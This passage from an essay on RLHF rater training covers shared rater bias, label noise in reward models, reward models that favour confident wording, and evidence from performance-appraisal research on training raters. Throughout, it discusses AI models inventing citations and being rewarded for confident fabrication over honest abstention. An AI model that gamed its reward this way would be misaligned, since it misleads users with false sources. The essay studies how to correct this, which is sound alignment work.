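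In their analysis, the size of the change also depends on how often the starting model shows each behaviour. A model that almost never abstains produces few abstentions to reward, so even good labels may change it slowly.

### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

Collecting more labels for each pair may not be enough to reach the target. Extra labels average out random errors, which fall in both directions, but not a bias that most raters share.

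The average of many labels estimates what the population of raters prefers, whether or not that preference is right (*Judging with Confidence*, 2025). If most raters prefer the invention, majority voting makes it more likely to win. At h = 0.3, one rater chooses the invention 69.5% of the time, but a majority of nine independent raters would choose it about 89% of the time. At h = 0.6, the same vote would reduce the invention's chance of being chosen from 44% to about 36%. Voting therefore helps only after raters have passed the break-even point.

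Those figures also assume that raters spot inventions independently of one another. In practice, some inventions may be obvious to nearly everyone and others to nobody. Suppose h is 0.6 because all the raters spot the same 60% of inventions and miss the same 40%. Inventions would then win about 40% of the time, however many raters voted.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version. As voters are added, the majority's error rate falls only as far as the share of cases in which shared circumstances make the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. It also gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth:

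n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Shared errors can make a majority vote much less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Human raters may make more varied errors, but they often share instructions, screens and deadlines. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, though this remains a hypothesis.

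Shared bias can also make repeated reviews unreliable. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give the example of a rater who prefers the longer of two answers and two reviewers who approve the label because they like long answers too. A system that treats each approval as independent evidence can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label. If reviewers would approve the label whether or not it was right, another approval provides no evidence that it is. Their alternative tracks two explanations for the approvals together, that the label is correct and that the reviewers share a bias, and weighs the cost of another review against that of a fresh label or a final arbiter. Where bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this method reduced expected losses by an average of 4.65% compared with one that tracked correctness and bias separately.

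This gain is modest, but the same principle applies to the lichen citation, where one person who checks the journal's table of contents adds far more than a tenth person reading the same two answers. Training also makes raters more alike, so teaching them a wrong rule can turn scattered errors into a shared one.

### What label errors do to a reward model

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested people for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of those pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 switches.

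One participant chose a hedged explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page instead showed an unhedged statement that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The experiment gives auditors a reason not to treat a plausible written explanation as proof that a rater checked the answer. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since a real labelling platform would have stored the original choice. The page also showed only one answer, which made a switch easier to miss. In 34.5% of the switched trials, the written explanation matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, so some people evidently remembered their choice but did not object to the switch.

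Wu then measured how wrong labels affect reward models by flipping some of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the average margin by which a small model scored preferred answers above rejected ones, while a larger model's margin halved at 32.6%. Yet the small model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% flipped, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

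The break-even arithmetic helps explain the difference. Flipping 16.3% of labels at random would reduce a win rate of 0.9075 to about 0.775. The score lead would drop from 2.28 to 1.23, but the same answer would still score higher, which is all an accuracy test measures. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that accuracy was similarly resilient, falling from 84.3% to 75.7% on a standard benchmark when half of its reward model's training labels were arbitrary.

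Accuracy can therefore look acceptable while the training signal weakens. Wu used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. By that measure, the model trained with half its labels flipped did no better than random choice, even though the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. It had also learned to rank answers partly by length.

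It also mattered which pairs were mislabeled. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu suspects that people's unstable choices fall mainly on close pairs, but the evidence for that comes from AI judges.

It is also unclear how many labels in HH-RLHF were wrong to begin with. Wu infers 10–15% from how often researchers agreed with the raters, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 38.97%. Some of the labels counted as wrong may reflect honest disagreement.

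### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Better labels may not be enough if the reward model favors confidence more than the labels do. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested for this bias by appending a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Language models trained with human feedback also stated higher confidence than they had before that training.

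Preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so raters can't have taught this preference directly. The reward models may have extended a weaker preference for confident wording. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model that penalised hedges far more heavily than its training labels did.

Even a small added preference for confident answers could cancel the benefits of rater training. Suppose the reward model gives confident answers one extra point on new questions because of their wording. Answering would then score higher than abstaining whenever confident answers won more than about 26.9% of the raters' comparisons. At h = 0.8, an invented answer wins 27%, so guessing would again score higher at every value of c.

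Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. One trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other adjusts rewards during training without changing the reward model, so that stated confidence raises the reward of an answer that scores above a running average and lowers the reward of one that scores below it. Both made stated confidence match accuracy more closely, with little loss of accuracy.

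Neither correction needs new labels, but both depend on the raters. The correction to the reward model treats the chosen answer as correct. If raters choose fabricated answers 69.5% of the time, this correction would mostly train the reward model to prefer fabricated answers stated with high confidence.

The problem has persisted in newer reward models. All five that *One Bias After Another* tested scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried a hedge. The paper also repeated the confidence test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". The correlation between the confidence a reward model preferred and whether it had identified the right answer ranged from close to zero to 0.35. Removing the internal pattern for confidence raised one model's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered another's from 0.35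 to 0.13, so developers would have to tune this correction for each model. *BiasReducer* (September 2026) still listed confidence among the reward-model biases it aimed to correct.

But a biased reward model does not always make the language model overconfident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with one of the reward models that had shown the bias, and the language model's stated confidence stayed at its original level. Confidence rose only when they added a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions.

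Lamparth and colleagues changed the reward directly, so their experiment doesn't show that teaching raters to ignore length would have the same side effect, but it does give developers a reason to check. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning and found that none had enough published evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user in the trained model's answers, alongside correctness.

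## Choosing between error warnings and training to a shared standard

A labelling programme can warn raters not to let an answer's confident tone mislead them, or it can train them to apply a shared standard. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study people at work, tested similar warnings for decades on people who rate employees' performance. The warnings changed the pattern of the ratings but usually didn't make them more accurate. Training raters to apply a shared standard worked better, though later research found a smaller benefit than early research had, and most of the research concerned behaviour that raters could see for themselves.

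### What trainees do in each type of training

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, sorted training programmes into four types: error, performance-dimension, behavioural-observation and frame-of-reference training. Trainees spend their time very differently in each.

Error training teaches raters to recognise common faults in their own marks, such as halo (giving a person similar marks on every quality because of a general impression), leniency (marking everybody too high) and central tendency (staying near the middle of the scale). *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) includes the script of such a session. The trainer announces that the next video shows a very good interviewer, a manager talking with a problem subordinate. Trainees watch the video and rate the manager, and the trainer copies their marks onto a flip chart. The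 trainer then picks out people who marked him high throughout, tells them that they have committed halo error, and asks the group how to avoid it. The announcement encouraged high marks throughout, but experts had given this manager 6.1 out of 7 for developing the subordinate and only 3.3 for controlling the interview.

In performance-dimension training, raters study the qualities they will judge, called dimensions, before they rate anyone. They discuss what each dimension covers and learn, for example, that controlling an interview is separate from building rapport. They may also help design or revise the rating scale, but they don't necessarily practise scoring or find out what score an expert would have given.

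Behavioural-observation training teaches raters to notice and remember behaviour. Some programmes teach them to keep notes or a diary. In the version that Pulakos (1984) describes in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, trainees memorised a list of important behaviours, wrote it out from memory twice, and practised keeping a mental count of each behaviour as they watched a video. The trainer encouraged them to observe the behaviours without judging how good or bad they were.

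Frame-of-reference training gives raters an explicit standard. Bernardin and Buckley proposed this training in 1981 as an alternative to error training. Trainees learn what each dimension means and what good, average and poor performance on it looks like. They then rate practice cases, and the trainer tells them the correct ratings and the reasons for them.

The boundaries between these types of training are blurred. The "accuracy training" in Pulakos's 1983 experiment included definitions, graded examples, practice and feedback. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) classifies it as frame-of-reference training, while *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) classifies it as performance-dimension training. Anyone auditing a labelling programme should therefore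 ask what the trainees did rather than rely on the name of the course.

### Error training changed the marks but not their accuracy

For many years researchers judged error training by whether it reduced halo and leniency in ratings. They assumed that ratings with less of either were more accurate, so they rarely checked. According to Stamoulis, only three published studies of error training before 1981 measured accuracy.

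Measuring a rater's accuracy requires a correct rating to compare against. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1977) made videos of people performing two jobs and had 14 expert judges rate each performance. The experts agreed closely (a median of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), so he used their average as the reference score.

Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, used such videos to test error training on 123 college students. The training significantly reduced halo, though more for one job than for the other, but did not improve accuracy. An earlier study of his, with managers, had much the same result.

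Bernardin and Pence (1980), as Stamoulis recounts, measured how far undergraduates' ratings fell from a set of target scores and found that students with error training were less accurate than students with no training. Bernardin and Pence also tested a 45-minute session on the dimensions of the job, which included examples of high, medium and low performance but no practice or feedback. Students who took this session were more accurate than the error-trained group but no more accurate than the untrained one. The experiment was therefore stronger evidence against error training than for training on job dimensions.

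Pulakos compared the two approaches more evenly. She randomly assigned 108 students to error training, accuracy training, both, or neither, with 27 in each group. Every training programme lasted about 90 minutes and used the same two practice videos and rating scales. All the students then rated six more managers on five dimensions, using a seven-point scale. The table gives the average results, with correlations converted back from the transformed values in the thesis. The halo column, which is still in transformed units, shows how much more strongly a rater's marks on different dimensions correlated with each other than the experts' scores did.

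| Training | Distance from reference score | Correlation with reference scores | Excess halo | Excess leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Error only | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

Error training removed nearly all the excess halo, but the trainees' marks were not significantly closer to the reference scores than those of untrained students. Their marks did correlate better with the reference scores, so the thesis's summary that error training had no effect on accuracy is a little too strong. Accuracy training had almost no effect on excess halo, but it produced the most accurate ratings on both measures. It also removed the leniency that remained after error training.

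Adding error training to accuracy training significantly reduced the correlation, from 0.84 to 0.77. Ratings also moved further from the reference scores, from 0.92 to 1.06 points away, but that difference was not significant. Only one of the two measures therefore provides significant evidence that the warnings did harm.

Pulakos suggests two possible reasons for the harm, though her design can't separate them. The combined course covered twice as much information in the same 90 minutes, so students may not have absorbed it all. Or the warnings may have drawn their attention away from the managers and towards their own ratings. Several students told her that they had spread out their ratings to "avoid the errors" when they would have preferred to rate some managers more uniformly.

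Students' inexperience probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Hedge and Kavanagh (1988) trained university supervisors and, as Stamoulis reports, found that error training made the supervisors' ratings correlate less with the reference scores.

### How warnings create a new habit

Bernardin and Pence explained their result by saying that error training teaches raters a new response set, or habitual way of filling in the form. A rater who is told that high marks show leniency and similar marks show halo learns that respectable marks have a lower average and more variety. Anyone can produce such marks without watching the employee more carefully. In the terms used earlier for true and false answers, the training changes response bias but not discrimination.

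The new habit improves accuracy only if real performances fit the recommended pattern, and they often don't. Employers try to hire capable people, and weak employees tend to leave, so most who stay may deserve high marks. A manager who prepares thoroughly for an interview may also control it well. Some of what psychologists counted as leniency and halo probably described the people being rated correctly, so a rater who removes it discards information.

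In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, Murphy and Balzer (1989) tested the old assumption that rating errors indicate inaccuracy. They pooled ten studies with 1,096 raters and correlated measures of halo, leniency and restricted range with four measures of accuracy. The average correlation was 0.05, so the errors accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the differences in accuracy. Even at the 90th percentile, after corrections for unreliable measurement and restricted range, the correlation was 0.11. They advise against using error measures as an indirect sign of accuracy.

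Inconsistent definitions may be part of the reason. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from three journals and found that researchers defined and calculated the same errors in different ways. But better definitions would not make the assumption true if halo is sometimes accurate. Pulakos cites an estimate by Cooper, based on four earlier studies, that halo and accuracy shared a median of 8% of their variance, and that raters with more halo tended to be slightly more accurate.

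A labelling programme could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose it tracks how often raters choose the more confident of two answers, and the share falls from 70% to 55% after a training course. The fall wouldn't show that raters had improved, because the share is an error measure and would drop whether they judged answers better or just became more suspicious of confident ones.

### How much frame-of-reference training helps

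Two meta-analyses estimate how much frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy. As Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report, Woehr and Huffcutt found an average improvement of d = 0.83, whereas *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) found 0.50. The newer analysis included more than four times as many studies, so 0.50 is the better figure to plan with. The gap may also reflect differences in how the studies measured accuracy.

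Here d is the difference in average accuracy between trained and untrained raters, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual raters vary. If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.50 means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters. A randomly chosen trained rater will be more accurate than a randomly chosen untrained rater about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if training had no effect. With a d of 0.83, the 69% rises to about 80% and the 64% to about 72%.

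The improvement can be small in practice. In Pulakos's untrained group, raters' average distance from the experts' reference scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, so a d of 0.50 would bring a rater about an eighth of a point closer. Her own accuracy training produced a much larger gain of 0.41 points.

The measure d' describes how well a rater tells true answers from false ones, and it is different from d despite the similar symbol. Converting one into the other requires the standard deviation of d' among a programme's raters. If that is 0.4, a d of 0.50 would raise the average d' by 0.2. Raters who spotted 30% of inventions before training would then spot about 37%, assuming they wrongly suspected 5% of true answers both before and after. Under the assumptions used for the break-even calculation, an invention would still win about 63% of its comparisons with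 an abstention, and raters would need to spot about 53% of inventions to reach break-even. Reaching it by better detection alone would take a d of about 1.5.

This arithmetic generously assumes that frame-of-reference training improves the detection of false claims as much as it improves ratings of managers. It also assumes that training changes only detection, although training to a standard might improve raters' choices more than their detection.

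#### Which kind of accuracy improves

Roch and colleagues found that training improved some measures of accuracy more than others. The largest gains included those in behavioural accuracy, which concerns the behaviours themselves, and Borman's differential accuracy. Researchers calculate Borman's measure by correlating a rater's marks for various people with the experts' marks for them, one dimension at a time.

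Critics regard Borman's measure as flawed because it ignores how far a rater's marks are from the experts'. A rater who marks everyone two points too low can still correlate perfectly with the experts. That is a serious fault if the marks decide who gets a bonus, but it matters less for preference labels, because a rater who is equally harsh on both answers in a pair still picks the right one. A measure that ignores severity is therefore closer to what a labelling programme needs.

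Cronbach's 1955 measures split rating accuracy into four components that a single score combines. Elevation measures whether a rater's marks are too high or too low overall. The other three measure how well the rater judges which people performed better overall, which dimensions were generally stronger, and what each person was particularly good or bad at. Stamoulis found that frame-of-reference training improved these last three. He had also expected the training to help most those raters whose standards were unusual to begin with, as Bernardin and Buckley had predicted, but the accuracy results didn't support this. A labelling programme therefore has little basis for training only the raters with unusual standards.

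#### Which part of the training does the work

The design of early comparisons often favoured frame-of-reference training. Stamoulis points out that in three of the studies, practice and feedback were largely confined to the frame-of-reference group, and in two of them this group also trained for longer. In one, it apparently trained for 30 minutes, while the error-training group trained for 15. Some of the benefit that researchers attributed to the shared standard could have come from practice.

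*Rater training*, an experiment in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, separated the parts of training and compared them with a more demanding control group. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. The training content increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

That result should concern anyone who plans to send raters a slide deck explaining the standard. The slides might well raise agreement between raters, which is easy to measure and looks good in a report, but agreement doesn't help when most raters favour the same invented answer.

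Observation training has a low profile, but it also did well in the meta-analysis. Woehr and Huffcutt estimated its effect on rating accuracy at 0.77, nearly as large as that of frame-of-reference training. However, the estimate is based on few studies, and not all of them agree. Heneman compared observation training, error training and a control course in a dissertation and found no support for the hypotheses.

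### Newer experiments with students and employees

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested the types of training separately and together. In their first study, 85 psychology students watched a 30-minute video of an office employee over five working days and rated how well he did his job. They did this before training, a few days later, and after a month. One group learned the dimensions and a shared frame of reference, one practised observation, one had error training, one had all of these, and one had no training. Three experts supplied the reference ratings.

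The error-trained students learned about rating biases, but their ratings didn't move closer to the experts'. Their average score on a test about the biases rose from 2.7 to 7.7 out of 10 and was still 7.4 a month later. On a nine-point scale, their ratings of the employee's work were 0.7 points from the experts' before training and 0.8 afterwards. Among students who had learned the dimensions and the frame of reference, the distance fell from 0.6 to 0.4 and then to 0.2.

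Students who received all the training did about as well as the frame-of-reference group, which seems to contradict Pulakos's finding that warnings make accuracy training less effective. The courses lasted between two and thirteen hours, so the combined one was probably less crowded than her 90-minute session. That fits her suggestion that students had too much to absorb, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

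The results for other judgements were less favourable. No programme brought students' judgements of citizenship, such as helping colleagues beyond one's formal duties, closer to the experts'. Students in every group, including the untrained one, became better at recalling what happened in a short film, presumably because they had seen it two or three times. Without an untrained group, the researchers might have credited the observation course with that improvement.

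In their second study, the researchers tested only the combined course and the frame-of-reference course, on 42 employees, most of them managers or professionals. The combined group rated both the work and the citizenship of the employee they were judging more accurately than the untrained group did. The work result is hard to interpret because the combined group's ratings were already closer to the experts' before training (0.7 points away, compared with 1.1 for the untrained group), and the researchers don't report that the groups changed at different rates. They also assigned people to groups by availability, not at random. The citizenship result is firmer because the combined group improved while the untrained group got worse.

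In *Beyond rating accuracy*, Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024) instead examined where trained and untrained ratings differ. They pooled data from four earlier studies, covering 471 students in total at three American universities. Of these, 302 had frame-of-reference training and 169 had a general session that explained the dimensions and showed a video about assessing performance. Each student rated two executives in a simulated meeting with a subordinate, one who had performed poorly and one who had performed well.

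The trained and untrained students gave the good performance similar marks, but the trained students gave the poor performance lower marks on five of the six ratings. The difference between the two performances accounted for 54.6% of the variation in the trained students' ratings and 33.5% in the untrained students', whose marks depended more on who was rating. The university where the training took place made almost no difference.

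Anyone running a labelling programme would want the same pattern, with training lowering raters' opinion of bad answers but not of good ones. If training had only made the students more suspicious in general, they would have rated both performances lower. But Gorman and colleagues used only one good and one poor performance, and the two executives may have differed in age, attractiveness or other ways that influenced the students. The untrained group also had no practice video, so practice could explain part of the difference here too.

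### What a reference score can prove

All of these results depend on treating the experts as right. In most frame-of-reference studies, experts set the correct scores, a trainer teaches the reasoning behind such scores, and researchers test whether the trainees' scores have moved closer to the experts'. A good result shows that trainees learned the standard, but not that the standard is correct.

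The experts also had advantages. The judges in Borman's project studied the scripts before rating the videos, and the actors were trying to portray particular levels of performance, so agreement of 0.97 doesn't mean that experts would agree as well about an ordinary employee. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues obtained agreement partly by removing the less popular answers from the questionnaire after the first round and asking their three experts to rate again. The experts then discussed whatever remained until they reached a consensus.

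Gorman and colleagues also mention that researchers have defined reference scores in different ways, that experts don't always agree, and that the difference between two ratings tends to be less reliable than either rating alone. These problems make it risky to compare effect sizes across studies.

Cotten (2004), in *An Examination of the Effects of Rater Training and Individual Prototypes*, showed that trainees will adopt a standard even when part of it is false. She first asked 130 students to list things that effective and ineffective professors do. For each dimension of teaching, she then took at least one behaviour that students considered ineffective and taught a new group that it was effective, falsely telling them that educational research supported this. The trained participants' picture of a good professor moved further towards what she had taught than that of untrained participants.

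Her trainees accepted a confident fabrication from their trainer. If a labelling programme's guidelines contain a mistaken rule, such as "an answer with a full citation is better supported", many of its raters will probably learn that too.

Preference labelling has one advantage over performance appraisal: a programme can check whether a cited paper exists by looking in a library catalogue or the journal itself, without relying on a panel's opinion. But the developer still has to decide how much worse an invented citation is than an admission of doubt, and when an abstention is too cautious to deserve the better mark. A rater's score on those questions will measure agreement with the developer's decisions.

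### Applying the findings to preference labels

Telling raters "Do not be swayed by confident tone" is error training. It warns them about a fault in their choices but doesn't help them judge whether a confident answer is true. A rater can comply by choosing fewer confident answers, true or false, much as Pulakos's students complied by spreading out their marks. In the earlier calculation, that kind of reduction made abstaining the better-rewarded choice more often, but it almost removed the reward for answering questions the model gets right.

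The warning may also target the wrong error, since Zhou and colleagues found no sign in preference data that raters reward added certainty. None of the experiments described here gave preference raters such a warning, so the case against it rests on a close analogy.

Frame-of-reference training would teach the same raters that "I could not confirm this" is better than an invented citation but worse than a correct one. They would practise on both kinds of pair until their choices matched the reference. The pairs with a correct citation matter as much as the others, because without them raters could score perfectly by always choosing the response that expresses doubt.

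This training would probably help most where raters recognise inventions and choose them anyway. As the break-even calculation showed, changing these raters' choices can be enough to make inventions lose more often than they win, even if raters detect no more of them than before.

The laboratory studies resemble preference work more than office appraisal in some ways. A manager may have to remember a year of someone's performance and then face that person, whereas a preference rater, like Pulakos's students, judges a stranger's material minutes after seeing it. Pulakos thought her training might be most relevant to short observational tasks.

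Other features of these experiments are less like preference rating. Most participants were students who rated a handful of videos soon after training, sometimes for course credit. Preference raters may judge answers for weeks, under time pressure and for pay. The longest follow-up among the experiments described here was a month. Field evidence exists, but *Frame-of-Reference Training Effectiveness* (2010) mainly investigated how trainees' motivation affected what they learned and whether they gained professional certification.

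The most serious difference is that the videos showed everything a rater needed to judge whether a manager had controlled an interview, and the training taught people what to look for. Even then, Pulakos found that accuracy training improved ratings on only three of the five dimensions. She suspected that those three had clearer examples. For instance, high marks for developing a subordinate required setting specific days and times to discuss progress, while high marks for rapport required warmth and support, which are harder to define.

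An invented citation may be worse than vague, since it can look exactly like a real one. An expert who knows that the lichen paper doesn't exist has information that isn't in the answer, and discussing good and bad examples won't give that information to a rater who sees only the text. Frame-of-reference training can teach the rater what to do about a false citation, but the rater still has to find out that the citation is false.

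Pulakos's later experiment gives another reason not to expect one kind of training to do both jobs. She divided 144 students into three groups. One was trained to judge the quality of a manager's behaviour, one was trained to observe and count particular behaviours, and one did an unrelated exercise. Half of each group then rated quality on a seven-point scale, and the other half reported how often each behaviour had occurred. The figures are average distances from the reference scores, so lower is better, and the two columns use different scales.

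| Training | Rating quality | Counting behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Judging quality | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Observing and counting | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated exercise | 1.36 | 0.41 |

Students trained to judge quality rated it most accurately, but they counted behaviours no better than students who had done role play instead. Training in counting halved the counting error and also improved the quality ratings somewhat, perhaps because those students remembered more of what they had seen. If the same holds for preference raters, teaching them which answer to rate higher will not make them better at checking whether its claims are true, but practice in checking claims might also improve their choices a little.

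## Writing the rating standard and running practice with feedback

Frame-of-reference training needs a standard to teach, and "value honest uncertainty" is too vague. Two raters could accept it and still disagree about whether a correct citation should lose marks for an unnecessary "I may be wrong". A usable standard is specific enough for raters to determine which answer to choose in a given pair.

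### Five answers to the lichen question

A rating standard can start from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). The Spec ranks five outcomes, from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one. OpenAI wrote the ranking for models, but a labelling programme can easily turn it into rules for raters. The table applies it to the lichen question, assuming this time that the paper exists and the programme has a copy.

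| Rank | Type of answer | Answer to the lichen question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct and confident | Gives the paper's authors, title, journal and year |
| 2 | Correct but needlessly hedged | Gives the same details but adds that they may be wrong |
| 3 | Honest "I don't know" | "I could not confirm this." |
| 4 | Wrong but hedged | Names an invented paper and adds that it might not be the right one |
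| 5 | Wrong and confident | Names an invented paper as a plain fact |

Many raters won't rank the answers in this order at first. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, which would put the third answer last.

The ranking determines which answer is preferred but not by how much, and the size of the gaps affects what a model learns. If a reward model scores the five types 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and a language model has a probability c of being right, a confident answer earns 4c − 2 points on average, a hedged one earns 2c − 1 and an abstention earns zero. The confident answer earns most when c is above 0.5 and the abstention earns most when c is below it, so hedging never has an advantage. If the confident wrong answer scores −4 instead, a confident answer earns 6c − 4 on average, and hedging earns most when c is between 0.5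 and 0.75.

Simple A-or-B labels can't convey these gaps reliably. If well-trained raters all choose the same answer, their labels show which answer is better but not by how much. A developer who wants a model to hedge when it is moderately sure would have to collect ratings such as "much better", train raters to reserve them for cases like confident fabrications, and use those ratings when fitting the reward model.

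### Disputed places in the ranking

A hedge on a correct answer is needless only if the model had good grounds for certainty. OpenAI gives the example of an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a formula computes from any text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so OpenAI treats "If I remember correctly" before the right hash as a minor fault. By contrast, a model that was only 60% sure of the citation for the lichen paper was honest to hedge even if the citation was correct, but a rater can't see how sure the model was. Raters could therefore penalise hedges on widely published facts and mark the pair as a tie when the fact is obscure.

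Whether a rater should penalize a hedge also depends on the stakes. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express doubt when the doubt would or should influence what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. A reminder to check a drug dose may therefore deserve no penalty, even if the dose is right.

Few people would dispute that a hedged correct answer is better than "I don't know", but some answers are so hedged that they make no usable claim. Raters could treat these as abstentions, however long they are. In OpenAI's example, a model asked why one company wants to buy another should describe what reports suggest and add that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI rejects a reply that says only that it is hard to say and all speculation.

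Abstentions are harder to grade, because some are unavoidable and others are a failure to try. When a user asks for the hash of "gremlin", which a model is unlikely to have memorised, OpenAI fully accepts "I'm not sure" with a pointer to a suitable tool. But it counts "This question is too hard for me" as a violation when the user has set a difficult maths problem. Admitting failure after trying several approaches is only a minor fault. A flawed solution that flags its doubtful assumption gets the same grade, although the general ranking puts a hedged wrong answer below no answer.

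Raters comparing two answers can ignore much of this difficulty. An avoidable abstention already ranks below both kinds of correct answer, so raters need to know whether it was avoidable only if they should sometimes prefer a wrong answer to it. That preference may be reasonable in mathematics, where a flawed solution can contain useful steps. It is hard to justify for an invented citation, which sends the user looking for a paper that doesn't exist. A standard could rank a flagged partial solution above a bare refusal on problem-solving tasks and still rank invented sources below every abstention.

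Raters also can't tell from "I could not confirm this" whether the model could have answered. The developer can check by asking the model the same question several times. If any answer is correct, the developer can pair it with the abstention. Raters who follow the ranking will then penalise the abstention without guessing whether the model could have answered.

Adding "I believe" to an invented citation would move it from fifth place to fourth at the bottom of the ranking without making it more useful. OpenAI still classes a wrong hash introduced by "I believe it's" as a violation, though a less serious one than the same hash without the hedge. To discourage token hedges, raters could give credit only for a hedge that identifies which claim is uncertain, and not for a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

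Many real answers are partly right, and the five types don't cover them. A model might name the right lichen paper but invent its page range. OpenAI advises models to leave out inessential details they are unsure of, so a correct citation with no page range should be rated above one with an invented range.

### Whose ranking raters apply

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, as extensions of the designers, sources of evidence, or authorities, and recommends dividing the rating task and choosing the appropriate role for each part. For example, raters can provide evidence about whether the lichen paper exists. The developer can decide how an invented citation ranks against an abstention and ask raters to apply that ranking to new cases.

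Coyne considers most mixtures of extension and evidence inconsistent because raters would be following two standards at once. He makes an exception for designers who want raters to track the facts, and the lichen task fits that exception.

Training largely rules out the third role. Coyne argues that raters could have authority only as independent representatives of the public, and that developers suppress that independence when they select raters for agreement, calibrate them with worked examples or overrule them. Frame-of-reference training calibrates raters with worked examples. A developer may have good reasons to teach raters the five-answer ranking, but should not then present their labels as the public's own preference.

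Nahar and colleagues' participants may have believed many of the false answers they rated, so their dislike of refusals is weak evidence of what they would want if they knew the truth. This weakens the case for letting public preference decide the rating standard.

Coyne's clearest example of extension is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, write that they aligned it to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They hired about 40 contractors through the companies Upwork and Scale AI, using four criteria:

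- how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for instance because they were toxic, sexual or political
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of model answers
- how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on the first two and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. Coyne finds the self-assessment out of place because it treats raters as knowing things the designers don't.

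The selection had a larger gap for fabrication, since none of the four criteria specifically tested whether a candidate could recognise an invented claim. Three concerned sensitive content, and agreement with the researchers' rankings would reward recognising an invention only where the researchers had noticed it themselves.

Coyne also criticises the instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because raters can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own views or community standards. All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but people can find an instruction clear and still understand it differently. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. For borderline cases, the researchers told raters to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which invites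 them to use their personal taste.

### Published instructions on truth and doubt

Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, then put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater following the training instructions could reasonably choose the invented lichen citation because it looked more helpful.

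Even the evaluation instructions might not have prevented that choice. Raters were supposed to prefer the more truthful output in most cases, except when the other output was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Lichen is a low-stakes subject and a full citation looks much more helpful than an admission of doubt, so the choice depends on whether raters count an invented source as only "slightly" less truthful. A standard for honest uncertainty should state that an invented source is always more than slightly less truthful.

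The same instructions include an example of misplaced doubt. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, "It's not totally clear" is the wrong answer because she didn't go to jail, and the model should say so. Raters need examples like this so that they don't treat every vague answer as humble.

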